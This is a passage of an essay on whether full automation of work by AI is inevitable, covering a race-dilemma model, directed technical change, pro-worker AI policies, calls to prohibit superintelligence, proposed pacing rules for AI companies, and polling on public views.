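Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible, which already leaves society a large choice. Suppose full automation would arrive in 2035 without restrictions and in 2055 with them. With restrictions, someone who is 30 today would lose her job at 59 instead of 39, and governments would have twenty more years to settle who owns the machines. The essay also invites readers to help speed up automation, which makes sense only if people's efforts affect its timing, and in that case other people's efforts can slow it down.

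The fear of falling behind is harder to dismiss. In a simple model, two countries, A and B, can each race towards full automation or hold back. The table shows a score for each result, and higher scores are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although they would each score 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race looks inevitable to either country alone, but it depends on the scores, which an agreement can change. If a treaty took 2 points from any country that raced, each would score one point more by holding back, whatever the other did, so both would hold back.

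A treaty works only if inspectors can detect cheating and other countries can punish it. It fails if the first country to automate becomes too powerful to punish. Its success therefore depends heavily on how quickly that country would gain an advantage and how large the advantage would be.

Many people inside the AI race describe it as a coordination problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Coordination may prove too difficult, but that would be a political failure and wouldn't show that technology makes full automation inevitable.

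### "Someone else will do it"

Even if full automation were certain, helping to bring it about could still be wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and do more harm. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences would tell him to accept. Williams thought this reasoning wrongly ignored the fact that George himself would be doing what he believes is wrong.

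In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. These arguments justify building it only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place and doesn't speed up everyone else too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

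The founders of Mechanize don't need to argue that full automation is coming anyway if they are right that it is good. If they are wrong, the argument shows at most that staying out wouldn't prevent the harm. A company that brings full automation forward by a year still bears some responsibility for the harm done in that year, even if somebody else would have got there later. And if five companies all reason this way, each may be right that withdrawing alone would change little, even though a lot would change if they all withdrew.

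### What decides which machines people invent?

Economists have a rival to the inevitability theory, which they call directed technical change. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that expensive labour encourages inventions that save labour. Acemoglu developed the modern version from the late 1990s. In it, companies choose what to invent by comparing expected profits. A rough formula is:

Profit from an invention = gain from each use × number of uses − cost of inventing it

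Prices and taxes affect the gain from each use of AI. The available data affects the cost of developing it, which is one reason AI could program before it could do most other professional work. Research culture affects which projects people consider in the first place. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the AI field treats AGI as its highest goal, and that this draws talent and money away from tools for workers.

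The British cotton industry provides unusually clear evidence for the theory. In the early 1860s, the American Civil War cut off much of the supply from the American South, which had provided most of Britain's cotton. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), the economist W. Walker Hanlon found that patents for machines that cleaned and prepared cotton then jumped.

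Prices moved as the theory predicts. Indian cotton first became cheaper relative to American cotton because its relative supply had grown. As the new machines came into use, its relative price returned to the pre-war level, although it was still more plentiful than before. Inventors had made an unpopular material more valuable, and supporters of pro-worker AI hope developers can do the same for people's skills.

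The cotton case is a limited guide to AI, because the war left the mills little choice and the inventors were improving familiar kinds of machine. Barnett and his co-founders also agree that incentives drive invention. They treat those incentives as beyond anyone's control, although governments set many of them. But the history of cotton doesn't show that governments could indefinitely stop inventors from developing machines that were far cheaper than people.

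### Nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for the US government to encourage pro-worker AI.

| Policy | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use its spending to favour AI that supports staff. Public insurance pays 43% of American health costs, and public money pays 92% of school costs |
| Expertise | Set up an AI division to advise other agencies |
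| Grants | Fund research on AI that works well with people. Federal spending on AI research was close to $3 billion a year in 2022–24 |
| Prizes | Let developers compete, instead of specifying a product in advance |
| Tax | Tax hiring and training people at the same rate as buying equipment and software |
| Competition | Examine mergers more strictly and stop dominant companies from pricing rivals out of the market |
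| Worker voice | Give unions and other groups a say, and limit untested or intrusive AI at work |
| Ownership of expertise | Give people more control over the use of their work to train AI |
| Licensing | Let nurses, paralegals and others do more with the help of AI |

The best-known tax figures come from a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, and software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In 2025 Congress permanently restored a rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, so the gap between the two rates has probably not closed.

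Suppose taxes add $30 to every $100 of labour and $5 to every $100 of software. An employer who pays $130 for a person's work would save money with software that costs up to almost $124 before tax, even though the worker costs only $100 before tax. Equal taxes would remove that incentive. But if the software costs $1, she will automate whatever the tax rates are. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that ideal taxes would raise employment by about 4%, which is a lot of jobs but wouldn't stop full automation.

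Public spending may have more influence. In 2009 Congress began paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalising those that didn't. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all of them in less than a decade. The policy changed what hospitals bought, but it is a poor example of choosing technology that helps workers. In a 2016 study of 57 American doctors, Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

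*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the critics' main objection, that officials lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies or foresee their effects on jobs. Spreadsheets, for example, didn't eliminate accountants and created new careers in financial analysis. The article recommends that the government invest in education, protect competition and strengthen the safety net instead.

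The objection is serious for public purchasing, grants and prizes, where an official has to judge which tools help workers. It is much weaker against equal taxes, competition policy or workers' rights over recordings of their work, because these leave the choice of technology to the market. The AEI article is also more optimistic than its evidence supports. It predicts that higher productivity will eventually raise wages, but in Korinek and Suh's model wages can collapse while output keeps rising.

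The nine policies don't all help the same workers. Looser licensing, for example, would help nurses partly at doctors' expense.

Politicians can also endorse pro-worker AI without trying to influence what companies build. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, promised policies to make workers more productive and better paid. *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda* (Frazier, 2025) reports that he mentioned immigration, training and schools. All three concern the supply of workers rather than the design of AI. Even the training was a long way off, because 72% of employers in a survey Frazier cites didn't offer it to all their staff.

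### Contracts and laws that reserve work for people

Some workers have won more direct protection. In October 2024 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days, partly over automation. Their union's current contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can bring in some new equipment, but only under rules that protect jobs.

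This shows that workers can block full automation, at least for six years at a time. But dockworkers have unusually strong bargaining power because a strike does enormous damage within days and employers can't move a port to another country, advantages that translators, for example, don't have. At ports where automated terminals would be cheaper, the ban also raises costs for everyone who buys the goods imported there.

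In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The law protects patients as well as jobs, but people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot that doesn't claim to be a therapist.

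### Calls to prohibit or slow AI

Other attempts to choose target the companies that build AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump.

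The statement doesn't say who would measure the consensus or the buy-in. It also wouldn't prevent full automation, because machines don't have to be superintelligent to take people's jobs.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is wider in scope, with 33 principles. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The principles include the same prohibition on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Acemoglu and Autor have also endorsed it.

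The text published by the Future of Life Institute opens by rejecting a "race to replace" people in most jobs. Yet none of its principles forbids an employer from replacing its staff. The most relevant one is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. This vagueness probably helped conservatives and trade unions sign the same document, but it postpones their disagreement over which jobs to protect.

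The companies themselves have now asked for limits. In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them as follows:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
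- **Testing:** the government or licensed testers examine the models, with power to block both release and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** companies can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have kept up.

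The wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and paperwork, but businesses that use many small custom models can't.

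This doesn't quite fit Amodei's proposal, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A hospital that adapted a small model to read its scans would be exempt. But Sacks has a point about a start-up about to catch up with Anthropic, because it would face rules that Anthropic had helped to write. The Declaration's signatories share some of this concern. One of their principles is that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

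Sacks had already argued in September that the companies could slow down by themselves, and that product liability, not official approval, should govern AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would make carelessness more expensive, but it can't stop a race in which each company fears losing to a rival that doesn't slow down.

Critics on the other side think Amodei is offering far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) says the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless. He imagines that Anthropic's models reach a dangerous level of capability after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. The legal minimum of 60 days would give about a year, and 90 days about a year and a half, though companies could keep working with their older models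 in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause research and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's five principles concern safety and speed. They would give workers and governments more time, but they don't cover whether AI should eventually replace people. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's earlier economic proposals, including wage insurance, capital accounts and tax incentives. Most of these would cushion the loss of work rather than prevent it.

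Congress may regulate AI in 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The Democrats, whose leaders want legislation, take control of both houses in January. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unenthusiastic.

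### What did 80% of voters choose?

Supporters of the Declaration say the public is on their side. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), conducted in February 2026, 80% of 1,004 likely American voters chose the first of two visions of AI and 10% chose the second.

Each vision combined several ideas. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the second, progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Neither fits someone who would love a machine to do her job but wants companies to pay for the harm they cause. She would probably choose the first and be counted as an opponent of replacement.

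The poll also asked about narrower choices.

| Topic | Declaration's side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| The two overall visions | 80% | 10% |
| Human control, or more independence for AI | 77% | 11% |
| Limits on AI in relationships and childhood | 73% | 15% |
| Broad responsibility for harm, or only for negligence and fraud | 72% | 15% |
| Preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits | 69% | 16% |

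Every narrower topic had slightly less support than the whole package, and the margin of error was 4.7 points. None of these questions was about whether machines should do people's jobs.

Other pollsters have used more neutral wording. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans about a single trade-off and stated the downside of each option. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine per cent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Declaration's poll therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate support for regulation.

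Public opinion looks less one-sided when a poll offers a middle option. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned, but 38% felt both equally. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that the Future of Life Institute's own poll from October 2025 found 64% in favour of the position in the Statement on Superintelligence and 5% for the status quo, so about three in ten chose neither.

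These polls are strong evidence that Americans want rules and human control, but much weaker evidence about whether people want to keep their work. When Shao and colleagues asked workers about particular tasks, the average answer leaned towards automation for nearly half of the tasks.

### Who is entitled to decide?

The Declaration says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work must not come from "unilateral corporate or government decree". That sounds right, but it doesn't say which countries' voters should decide. American voters elect the government that regulates most of the leading AI companies, but the results will also affect people in Kenya or the Philippines, who can't vote in American elections.

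Some governments without a leading AI company are trying to gain influence. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The European Union could have some influence this way because its market is so large, but a small, poor country would mostly deprive its own people of those companies' services.

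A few countries, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, can also affect how fast others build leading AI models without building one themselves. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and factories in Taiwan make most of these chips.

People outside the AI powers also don't all want the same thing. A rule that AI may only assist a doctor protects patients and jobs in Oslo, where there are plenty of doctors. In a district with no radiologist, the same rule could mean nobody reads the scans. If rich countries agreed to prohibit machines that work alone, they would impose a burden on people who had no part in the decision, just as an AI company does when it takes risks on everyone's behalf.

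One answer is to give each decision to the people who would bear its consequences. A hospital's use of AI mainly affects its patients and staff, so a country can decide that for itself, whether or not it has an AI company. Losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, so every country has a claim to be heard before anyone builds one. But waiting for every country to agree could take decades, and the companies would keep building in the meantime. The Statement on Superintelligence would instead make the companies wait. Someone who expects AI to cure her illness and someone who expects it to be a catastrophe will disagree about whether that is fair, and a vote would settle what happens without showing that either was wrong.
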